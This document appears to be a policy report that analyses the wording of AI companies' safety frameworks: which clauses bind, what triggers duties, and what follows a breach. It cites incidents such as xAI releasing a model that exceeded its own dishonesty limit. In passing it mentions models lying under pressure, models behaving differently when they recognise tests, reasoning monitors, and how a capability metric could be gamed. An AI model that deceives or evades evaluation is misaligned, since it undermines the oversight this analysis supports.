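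| Board committee | Checking decisions and obtaining reports | "can review", "require" | May |
| Board | Reversing a decision or ordering another course | "may reverse", "mandate" | May, "where necessary" |

OpenAI's framework expressly permits Leadership to decide without the advisory group. Without that permission, a reader could fairly infer that Leadership must wait for the group, because the group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, and Leadership approves or rejects those recommendations. The group still has a duty to review the evidence, but proof that OpenAI released a model before the group looked at it would not prove that Leadership broke the framework.

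OpenAI explains the permission by adding that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", which suggests it is meant to stop advisers from blocking a decision by never finishing their review. However, the permission isn't limited to that situation, so a coder must take it to apply at all times. Coggins and colleagues read it as also allowing Leadership to bypass risk evaluations. The wording doesn't go that far, because Leadership could decide without its advisers and still have to wait for staff to run the tests.

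The board's powers partly make up for this. If Leadership decides alone, the board may reverse the decision, and the committee can demand the information it needs to recommend a reversal. These powers matter because using them changes what Leadership must do next. But "may" doesn't require the board to review any particular decision, and reversing a release decision helps little if the release quickly causes harm.

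Coggins and colleagues also doubt the committee's independence because, they say, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads it. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the original members, which was out of date. OpenAI reconstituted the committee in September 2024 with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair and without Altman. Their other reason is better. OpenAI's board publicly tried to hold Altman to account in 2023 and failed, which gives reason to doubt that the committee could use the powers it has on paper.

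Stelling and colleagues judged the same arrangements much more favourably. They gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory group and 90% for its board committee, but only 50% for having someone who can challenge management, citing the rule that lets Leadership decide without the advisory group. The two studies disagree less than it appears, because OpenAI has done well at writing constitutive statements, which create bodies and describe their work, but has written fewer statements that oblige Leadership to wait for those bodies or follow their advice.

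### Doing, trying, reporting and considering

The six-part test also covers whether an outsider could see that the actor had complied. The table sorts clauses from three companies' frameworks by the kind of act they concern. Stelling and colleagues quote the OpenAI clauses, and Zhu quotes the Microsoft clause.

| Clause | Kind of act | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind releases a model past a misuse threshold only after internal approval | Doing | The release, but not the approval |
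| Google DeepMind "seek[s] to apply appropriate scaffolding" (tools and prompts that help a model perform) in its tests | Trying | Little, unless the company publishes its test methods |
| OpenAI compiles evaluation results for its advisory group | Reporting internally | Nothing, unless OpenAI publishes the report |
| OpenAI releases information about its test results for major deployments | Reporting publicly | Whether it published, and what |
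| Microsoft holds "an explicit discussion" of possible improvements to its framework at least every twelve months | Considering | Nothing directly |
| Google DeepMind "may also consider disclosing" information to other outside organisations | Considering | Nothing, and no breach is possible |

A duty to report may be a better substitute for a duty to act than it looks, because publication is often the only act an outsider can confirm without the company's help. If OpenAI released a major model and published nothing about its testing, anyone could notice. People could still disagree about which deployments are "major", and a published result may be incomplete or wrong, but the dispute would at least start from something both sides could read.

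A duty to try is harder to test. A company that made no attempt would breach it, but a poor result doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have tried and failed. Evidence of its effort is usually in internal records. The word "appropriate" makes Google DeepMind's clause on scaffolding even weaker, because the company decides what its tests should have included.

Duties to consider something require the least. Microsoft's promise of a discussion has a firm verb ("will") and a fixed interval, so it would score well on strength and timing, but the company could keep it by holding a short meeting that changed nothing. In the version Stelling and colleagues scored, xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are material and unjustifiable. Shutting down a system is about the most drastic step a developer can take, and outsiders would probably notice it, but "may"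 lets xAI leave the system running without violating the commitment. A single score for how strong a clause sounds would blur the difference between Microsoft's firm promise of a discussion and xAI's option to shut down a system.

Changing the verb can also alter a duty while the deontic stays the same. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that its framework "will be updated at least once a year", but in version 3.1 that it "will be reviewed at least once a year". An outsider could check the first promise by looking for a new version. The company could keep the second with a review that nobody outside sees and that leads to no change. There is a good case for the new wording, since a company should not have to rewrite a sound policy just to meet a deadline. But Google DeepMind could have kept the promise checkable by committing to publish the result of each review.

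### A scale of strength

Crawford and Ostrom's grammar has only three deontics, and many verbs in safety frameworks fit none of them well. Zhu arranged these verbs on a four-level scale to decide whether a revision had weakened a commitment.

| Level | Wording on Zhu's scale | Example from Google DeepMind's version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Must, will, commit to, or a present-tense description of practice | External deployments "take place only after" approval |
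| Second | Intend to, aim to, expect to | "We aim to share relevant information" with government authorities |
| Third | May, could, consider | "We may also consider disclosing" information to others |
| Weakest | Recommend, encourage | "We recommend a security level" for each critical threshold |

The scale works well for showing whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. Few readers would dispute that moving from "will" to "aim to" weakens one. The distances between levels have no particular meaning, so numbering the levels and averaging them would be a mistake. Strength is also only one of the six features Zhu examined, along with scope, threshold, actor, disclosure and consequence. Most of the important changes concerned the other five, so a study that tracked only verbs would have missed them.

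The most debatable choice is to put the descriptive present at the top. "We test every model before release" has no deontic, so under the 1995 grammar it is a strategy, a report of what the company does. Zhu treats it as equal to "we must test every model before release", reasoning that policy documents express standing commitments in the present tense. A company that publishes its procedures in this form invites people to rely on them. But if it later dropped the test, it could say that the sentence was true when written and was never a promise to continue the practice.

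This report codes a present-tense sentence as an implied "must" if it describes a procedure within the company's control and appears among the steps the company sets out for itself. Background descriptions stay coded as strategies. For example, Google DeepMind's statement that its security infrastructure "is continually improved" describes a general habit rather than a step that someone could skip.

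At the bottom level, when Google DeepMind recommends a security level, it describes the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply. The attribute has changed along with the verb and is now the whole industry. Google DeepMind's own criteria let it proceed with less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate in some other way. The industry recommendations in Anthropic's current policy likewise address all developers. So "recommend" may express a strong "should" for others without committing the company that wrote it.

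Passive sentences also cause problems for Zhu's selection rules. Under these rules, a sentence counts as a commitment only if its grammatical subject is the developer or a named role inside it. Yet one of Zhu's own model cases has "the safety case" as its subject. A coder who applied the rule strictly would have to discard that sentence, along with many of the statements in which a company avoids naming an actor. It is better to restore the missing actor before deciding whether a sentence is a commitment.

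### When "will" is not a promise

"Will" appears at the top of the scale, but English speakers also use it to predict. Google DeepMind promises that it "will review the Framework periodically", but it is predicting other companies' behavior when it writes that its security recommendations "will only be effective" if the entire field applies them. Replacing "will" with "must" separates the two uses. "We must review the framework" keeps its sense, while "our recommendations must only be effective if everyone applies them" makes almost no sense. Another test is whether the company controls the outcome, since nobody can comply with or break a forecast.

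Some sentences pass both checks but are still doubtful as commitments. Google DeepMind writes that "central to most response plans will be the application of the mitigations" it describes later. The word "most" makes this a description of the typical plan, although it sounds like a commitment because the company controls its response plans. Google DeepMind could omit the mitigations from any one plan without making the sentence false.

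A third use of "will" creates a status. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches none of the company's thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". This is a constitutive statement, so a coder who counted every "will" as a strong duty would misclassify it.

OpenAI's advisory group "will strive to" keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating severe risks. If "will" is coded as the deontic and "strive" as the aim, the group has a strong duty to make an effort. Alternatively, the whole phrase can be treated as equivalent to "aim to", which is on the second level of Zhu's scale. The first coding follows the words more closely, but it gives an odd result when a company uses the present tense. Google DeepMind writes that "we strive to learn" from monitoring its models after release. As a present-tense practice, this would go on the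 top level, above "we intend to learn". This report still uses the first coding, so it records "must try" and leaves the softness in the aim, where a reader looking for an observable act will find it.

"As appropriate" is the most common discretion clause, wording that lets the bound actor decide whether or how a duty applies. Its effect depends on what it modifies. Google DeepMind writes that, throughout a model's development, "we conduct our risk management process as appropriate". The phrase could cover how often the company runs the process, how thoroughly, or whether it runs it at all at a given stage. The verb "conduct" still belongs on the top level of the scale. But to prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that the company had ignored its own view of what was appropriate, which only the company knows.

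Google DeepMind's clause on updating safety cases shows several of these problems. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, version 2.0 provided that the safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revisions to the company's threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" (monitoring after release). Zhu calls this change "modal drift" and codes it as a weakening.

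Version 3.0 changed more than the verb. Version 2.0 identified two kinds of work that would lead to updates, and version 3.0 replaced them with monitoring and added a test of necessity. As written, the new sentence has monitoring decide what is necessary. Only a person or body can decide that, so the coder has to add one, presumably inside Google DeepMind, that the company does not identify.

"May" could mean that an update is permitted or that one is possible. The second is more likely, because the company hardly needs its own permission to update its own safety case. On either reading, failing to update could not count as a breach. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind dropped "if deemed necessary" and wrote that the documents "may be updated as a result of" monitoring. The wording no longer implies an unnamed judge, but it keeps the "may". The next sentence says that material updates "will be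 submitted" for review, which sounds firm but requires nothing until the company has chosen to make an update.

### How the EU AI Act uses "shall"

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines how a computer could represent the duties in the EU's main AI law. According to the paper, the Act uses "shall" for obligations, "shall not" for prohibitions, and "may" or "is empowered to" for permissions. "Is empowered to" is useful because it distinguishes an authority's legal power from a mere freedom to act. Safety frameworks generally use "may" or "can" both for a board's power to reverse a decision and for something a company might do.

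Lawniczak and Benzmüller add that "shall" in legal texts can create or define something without obliging anyone, though in the Act it mainly imposes duties. Article 6, for example, sets out when an AI system "shall be considered to be high-risk". Google DeepMind's "will be deemed" does the same. Counting "shall" in a statute would therefore overstate the number of duties, as counting "will" does in a framework.

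Some sentences in the Act also have a subject that can't owe a legal duty. Under Article 8, high-risk AI systems "shall comply" with certain requirements, and Article 16 makes providers, broadly the companies that develop the systems or have them developed, responsible for ensuring that the systems comply. Lawniczak and Benzmüller treat this link between a duty and a type of actor as a separate feature that any formal version of the Act has to capture. A company that writes its commitments in the passive could similarly add one section that assigns each task to a role.

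Discretion in the Act tends to be narrower than in the frameworks. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the law must immediately take the corrective action necessary to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The phrase lets the provider choose among the four remedies but doesn't excuse doing nothing. Under Article 36, if a body that checks whether AI systems meet the Act's requirements no longer qualifies, the authority that supervises it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its status "as appropriate", and the Act bases that choice on how serious the failure is. A court could decide that an authority or a provider had chosen badly, whereas nobody outside Google DeepMind has a comparable role under its framework.

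The law is not always precise. Lawniczak and Benzmüller list phrases such as "strictly necessary" and "to the extent to which" as matters of degree that ordinary logic handles badly. But the law's duties do not vary in strength as Zhu found they do in company documents. In experiments, Lawniczak and Benzmüller translated the Act's list of prohibited practices into a standard logic of duties and permissions, and automated tools reasoned about it correctly. That logic can represent what someone must, must not or may do, but it has no symbol for what someone aims to do.

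### What OpenAI's framework allows and demands

Coggins and colleagues instead used the theory of affordances to measure the strength of OpenAI's framework. An affordance is a link between an object and a person that makes some action possible or more likely. For example, a flat plate on a door makes people more likely to push it. The model they used sorts these effects by force: an object may allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand, or refuse an action. A car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt "requests" the action, and a car that won't start until then "demands" it. Demands and refusals are the strongest because nobody can work around them. The effects also depend on the person, including whether they know about the object, can use it, and have social or institutional backing for doing so.

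They applied this scale to the framework's clauses on Leadership, the advisory group and the board committee. They also compared the risks the framework covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories.

- The framework requests evaluation of some risks in three of the 24 categories and demands evaluation of none. In three more categories, it requests some research.
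- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous models, especially if rivals have done so.

The first finding depends partly on the choice of catalogue. The 24 categories include inequality, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, which a document about sudden, catastrophic harm could reasonably leave to other policies. OpenAI describes the framework as part of a wider set of safety measures, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the company tests for other problems, including bias and deception.

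The second finding overstates the text. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. It had earlier released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. With those levels removed, no special duty applies below High. In the grammar, deployment below High is therefore permitted, and a permission neither encourages nor discourages. Coding the text as "encourages" would require evidence that OpenAI wanted such models released, beyond the ordinary commercial reasons for releasing any model.

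The third finding is the best supported, because it rests on the clauses that let Leadership reject the advisers' recommendations and decide without them, but the affordance labels still lose some detail. Coggins and colleagues classify the board's power to reverse a decision as a "request" for safety interventions, and they use the same label for the advisory group's work of reviewing evidence and recommending safeguards. The board would break no duty if it never reversed a decision, whereas the group would fail at its task if it never reviewed any evidence.

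To explain why the framework demands nothing, Coggins and colleagues write that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". They are right that a document cannot physically stop a chief executive from releasing a model, but that is true of any document, however it is worded. If OpenAI changed every "can" and "may" in its framework to "must", the result would still be a PDF. The EU also publishes the AI Act as a PDF, and the Act differs from the framework because it has regulators and courts behind it.

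Their own coding supports this. They write that the framework "refuses" any attempt by the advisory group to block Leadership's decisions. Refusal is one of the two strongest effects in their model, so if a PDF is too weak to demand anything of the chief executive, it should also be too weak to refuse anything to the advisers. The refusal probably has force because the company's hierarchy lets the chief executive overrule the advisers, whatever the document contains. A demand on the chief executive would likewise need someone with the authority to enforce it. Their model includes this under institutional backing, but the argument from the PDF leaves it out.

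The grammar codes a clause's wording separately from any penalty for breaking it. The advisory group's duty to review evidence has an implied "must" but no "or else", so it is a norm. Leadership's freedom to decide without the group is a permission. The affordance analysis is right that neither guarantees safety, but a law that penalized breaking the framework could turn the duty into an enforceable rule. The law would not change the permission, because Leadership cannot break a clause that lets it do as it chooses.

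## What sets a duty off

Most of the strongest promises in safety frameworks apply only after a particular event, usually a model reaching a threshold, so a company may never have to act on a firmly worded duty. The company that made the promise usually decides whether the threshold has been reached. As before, codings not credited to a published study are original to this report.

### Five parts of a usable trigger

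Suppose the shared kitchen has a fridge with this notice on its door: "If the office manager's Monday check finds the thermometer above 8°C, the manager must throw out the milk that day." The notice settles five things:

- an event (the fridge has become too warm)
- a way to measure it (the thermometer, with a limit of 8°C)
- a time for measuring (Monday)
- someone who decides whether it has occurred (the office manager)
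- an action that must follow (throwing out the milk that day)

Without the thermometer, colleagues could argue about what counts as warm. Without the Monday check, nobody would ever have to look.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", a clause that names an event but gives no way to measure it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, describes how the clause worked in practice in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Google's evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that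 the company had run further safety tests. A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase, but Google could answer that abstract puzzles have little to do with severe risk, and the clause doesn't settle which reading is right.

xAI has the opposite problem, events with no action attached. In the June 2026 version of its framework, xAI (2026) lists four "trigger points", including the release of an updated model and a serious incident. But the company "may" run evaluations at these points, and the points "may include" the four on the list, so none of them starts a duty. The firm promise in that passage is a full risk assessment at least once a year.

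The timing of an evaluation can depend on the calendar or on changes in the model. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to consider a new comprehensive assessment once a model had accumulated six months of fine-tuning or had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed. Effective compute is a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms. Zhu treats the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months as the replacement for this rule. Naver, the South Korean internet company, once aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Outsiders can check a calendar deadline much more easily, but a model can improve a great deal between two dates.

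### Conditions that start a duty and exceptions that cancel it

"Halt if the model reaches the threshold, unless the board approves" is logically equivalent to "halt if the model reaches the threshold and the board has not approved", but the two can differ in effect when the facts are uncertain. If the model has reached the threshold and nobody can establish whether the board approved, the first wording still requires a halt, because the exception is unproven. Under the second, the duty never starts, because part of the trigger is unproven. A drafter can therefore decide who bears the risk of missing evidence by moving a fact between the trigger and the exception.

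The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was about which conditions set off a duty. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for "large-scale internal deployment". As Gallagher recounts, the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The AI safety commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

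The framework's layout mostly supports the view that the duty does not depend on autonomy. OpenAI's table mentions autonomy in the column that explains the risk, but not in the column that lists the safeguards. A coder would normally record the explanation as context, not as a condition. OpenAI reads the duty as applying only to models with autonomy. This reading has some basis, since the explanation describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" autonomy. But OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate autonomy, so on its reading the duty depended on a fact it could not reliably establish. The framework could have avoided this by treating lack of autonomy as an exception, which would require OpenAI to apply the safeguards unless it had shown that the model lacked autonomy.

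A clause also needs a point at which the duty ends. When a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read strictly, the halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard down, even if it has not put the safeguards in place. Another passage would still require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but that duty is harder to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

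### Current clauses compared

The table codes six clauses from the four companies. Anthropic's first clause dates from version 3.0 of its policy, and the company lists no change to it in its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3.

| Clause | What starts the duty | Numerical? | Who judges | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when in the lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | No | Anthropic | It requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays work as needed |
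| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Three to six months pass | Yes | Anyone | It publishes a report |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | No | OpenAI, with its advisory group | It halts development until it has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or has sped up progress fivefold for several months | Partly | OpenAI, with its advisory group | It halts development until it has specified safeguards |
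| Google DeepMind, misuse | The model reaches a critical threshold for misuse | No number in the clause | Google DeepMind | It releases the model externally only after internal approval |
| xAI, risk acceptance | xAI is about to develop, release or use a model | No | xAI (implied) | It proceeds only if someone has determined that the risks are acceptable |

Only the Risk Report clause has a trigger that an outsider can check alone. Checking OpenAI's fivefold figure would require knowing how long the company took to make comparable progress in 2024 and what it counts as a new generation (its example is the step from its o1 model to o3). Every release triggers xAI's clause, so the event is easy to see, but it is hard to judge what counts as "acceptable".

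OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a company may act before it has determined whether a model has Critical capabilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and did not announce a halt to development. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to read its reasoning and interrupt risky actions. The company presented these steps as a way for "further development of this model" to happen safely.

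This response was substantial and perhaps sensible, but an outsider could not tell from the August announcement whether the duty to halt had started, or whether OpenAI had already specified the safeguards that would end it. The duty applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI did not report that Astra had reached it until September 1.

Anthropic faced the same difficulty in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. That test needs some judgement too, but comparing two models is much easier than deciding whether one can do a researcher's job.

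### The threshold that lost its "2x"

Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Zhu quotes it from versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's framework.

| Element | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in AI development | "Can or has been used" | "Has been used" |
| Size of the effect | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | "substantially accelerating" |
| Baseline | "2020-2024 rates" | "historical rates" |

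Zhu codes the change as a weakening because the threshold no longer includes a number. But "e.g." made the doubling only an example of substantial acceleration, and Zhu's own coding rules treat a change to an illustrative example as immaterial if the rule stays the same. The new baseline is better evidence of weakening, because "historical rates" could refer to any period the company chose, whereas AI progress between 2020 and 2024 had some definite speed, even if people would dispute how to measure it.

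The missing "can" may matter most. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the threshold by being able to speed up research, even if no one had yet used it that way. Under version 3.0, the speed-up must already have happened. An actual speed-up is easier to establish than a potential one, but a duty meant to prepare a company for faster progress then starts only after progress has become faster. Either kind of evidence is enough to meet OpenAI's self-improvement threshold. OpenAI labels the superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one.

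Anthropic kept a numerical threshold but still had to clarify what it measured. Version 3.0 of its policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ widely because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. It revised the threshold again in July 2026, according to a changelog that Zhu reproduces. If Google DeepMind had kept its "2x", it would have faced the same question about what had to double.

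### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025, set a much more exact threshold. Its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure (xAI (2025)). In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the question neutrally, and they count a lie if the marketing assistant's answer contradicts the neutral one.

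Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety summary for a coding model, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), following the watchdog AI Lab Watch, reported the release as a violation.

Gallagher writes that xAI justified the release by arguing that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but the model card doesn't contain that argument or mention the 50% limit. In the card, xAI writes that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model is intended for coding and the company does not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. xAI is claiming that the risk was low, not that the rule had an exception. That claim also fits poorly with an earlier passage in the card, where xAI says it ran the usual tests because people could use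 the model for general chat.

The framework did contain a possible exception. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch argues that the limit applied "full stop", whatever a model's capabilities or use. That is true of the sentence containing the limit, but two pages later xAI wrote that for a particular "type of release" the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. A coding model could count as a type of release, but xAI did not invoke this passage or weigh benefits against risks in the card. The framework's example was a release to trusted parties who would use a model for cyber defence, which is much narrower than the release of Grok Code Fast 1 through xAI's business interface and other companies' products.

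On the ordinary reading, xAI broke its own rule, since a criterion for deployment has little purpose if the company can fail it and deploy anyway. A literal coder could also object that the threshold sentence is constitutive, because it defines a criterion and has no "must not", and that xAI introduced its thresholds as ones it "may utilize".

The time of measurement was also unclear. xAI wrote in its launch announcement that it had "quietly released" the model a week earlier under the codename "sonic", and had then deployed several new versions in response to feedback. The card's MASK score is for the final version. Some users therefore had earlier versions before xAI published any score, and the framework does not specify whether such a trial counts as deployment.

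Later models scored close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a rate of 47% for that model when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not, and the rule did not specify which mode counted. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. (She calls this an honesty rate but evidently means dishonesty, since she describes it as just under the threshold.) xAI kept both the limit and the possible exception in its December 2025 framework, which it presented as complying with California law (xAI, 2025). By April 2026 it was testing with a modified version of MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), so a score no longer showed directly whether a model met a limit written for the original. The June 2026 framework has no MASK limit.

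The episode supports numerical triggers in one respect, which is that outsiders could identify the problem within weeks because xAI had named a public benchmark, set a limit and published the result. Its other limit allowed a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions, but on an internal test. AI Lab Watch noted that xAI did not report whether the model had met that limit.

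But a trigger can be easy to check and still measure the wrong thing. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model puts helpfulness above honesty when its instructions push it towards a particular conclusion. This has little to do with whether a model would secretly pursue its own goals, which is the more serious worry about losing control of AI. The limit was also lenient, because evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model could meet it while giving few honest answers. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%.

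### When rivals change the duty

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, within four limits, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it would have to assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

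The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new one protects fewer people. But several companies could each use the others' releases as a reason to relax. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival only partly prevents this. If its safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 60, OpenAI could drop to 61 and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Of the four limits, public acknowledgement is the only one that an outsider could simply observe being met.

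Google DeepMind introduced a looser allowance in version 3.0 of its framework. According to Zhu's summary, the company can consider marginal risk relative to competitors when making deployment decisions. In Anthropic's policy, competitors instead help determine whether a duty starts. That policy no longer includes Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.

| Company | How rivals affect the duty | What happens if the facts are unclear |
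|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's release can weaken an existing duty | The full safeguards stay in place |
| Google DeepMind | Competitors' risks are one factor in a decision | The company uses its judgement |
| Anthropic | The duty starts only if no competitor is close behind | The duty does not start |

OpenAI's arrangement is the most cautious of the three on paper, because the company must confirm something before it can do less. Anthropic must do more only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead, and its duty to delay lasts only while it believes that lead is significant. With several companies releasing strong models within months of each other, that condition will rarely hold. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't require it to pause.

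### Whether exact triggers are premature

Many people in the field think it is too early to write precise triggers. Engineers can measure the pressure in a reactor, and accountants largely agree on how to count a bank's capital, but nobody has a comparable method for measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon. xAI notes in its frameworks that a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. A wrong number can be worse than none because a company may work to satisfy it and neglect dangers the number doesn't capture.

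Strict triggers can also distort the tests, because the more burdensome the consequence, the stronger the temptation to find that the trigger has not occurred. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

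These are good reasons to distrust a particular number, but weaker reasons to leave the rest of the trigger vague, because a clause can specify who decides and by when even if nobody knows the right threshold. For example, OpenAI could write, "If early tests cannot rule out a Critical capability, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group must publish a decision within 14 days. Until then, we will treat the model as Critical." Under this clause, the deadline for Astra would have been August 21, eleven days before OpenAI reported its conclusion, and anyone could have seen that it had passed.

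Deadlines have drawbacks too. Anthropic defended its late evaluations in 2024 by saying the delay had improved them, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations partly to avoid rushed work. Treating uncertain cases as dangerous would also hold back some models that turned out to be harmless. A company could reduce both problems by allowing one extension, provided it published the reason. A named decision-maker would still face the pressure that Karnofsky described, so it matters whether that person can safely give an unwelcome answer. Anthropic took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But the reviewers do not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

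### Perplexity as a shared limit

A single numerical measure of capability for the whole industry would avoid some of the disputes over each company's own thresholds. Laboratories could agree on a series of capability limits, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity is one possible measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

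perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and perfect prediction gives 1. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity that models could not go below without approval.

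This measure has advantages over most of the thresholds above. It takes little computation and gives a single number, and nobody has to decide what "substantial" means. The laboratories would still have to agree on the test text, how to compare models that divide words differently, when to measure, and who would judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make it much better at writing software or doing research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

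The measure would also be easy to game. To stay above the floor, a developer could make its model look slightly worse at prediction than it is by flattening the model's probabilities, so that it was less confident in every token but still ranked the same one first. Perplexity would rise, but the model's most likely answer to any question would not change. An inspector with full access to the model could probably detect such a crude trick. Using reinforcement learning instead would be much harder to object to, since companies have good reasons to use it anyway.

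These weaknesses are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone to decide when a model needs more safeguards. They matter less if a low score only obliges a developer to run a fuller evaluation by a fixed date. Anthropic's earlier policy used effective compute in roughly this way, to decide when to evaluate a model more closely. Companies could still game such a trigger, but if they also had to evaluate every model at regular intervals, a misleading score would only delay the evaluation.

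## What the voluntary documents say happens after a breach

Safety frameworks specify many consequences, but nearly all of them apply to models. A company may describe in detail what it will do when a model crosses a threshold but write almost nothing about what happens to the company if it doesn't do it. In institutional grammar, a consequence is an "or else" only if it follows a breach, so a promise to withhold a dangerous model doesn't qualify. As before, codings not credited to a published source are original to this report.

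### Consequences for models and for companies

The notice on the office fridge requires the manager to throw out the milk if the fridge has become too warm. This is a duty under the notice rather than a punishment for ignoring it. A manager who leaves the milk there has broken the notice, but the notice sets no penalty for doing so.

Many of the strongest clauses in safety frameworks require the developer to stop work on a model or withhold it. OpenAI halts development of a Critical model, Meta stops developing a model whose risks it cannot mitigate, and Google DeepMind holds back some models until someone inside the company approves their release. These steps could cost a developer a great deal of money, but a developer that ignores them and releases the model keeps the revenue. In the game from Ostrom's 2005 chapter, a fine reduces what a player gains by cheating, whereas a duty to halt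 reduces what a player gains by cooperating and so makes cheating more tempting unless there is a separate penalty.

Keeping a product off the market can be a sanction if someone other than its maker orders it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can recall a medical device or withdraw the manufacturer's authorisation to sell it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates the FDA's oversight of AI-based devices "strong" on accountability, partly because of these powers. Unlike a manufacturer that has lost its authorisation, a developer that halts its own model can lift the halt itself.

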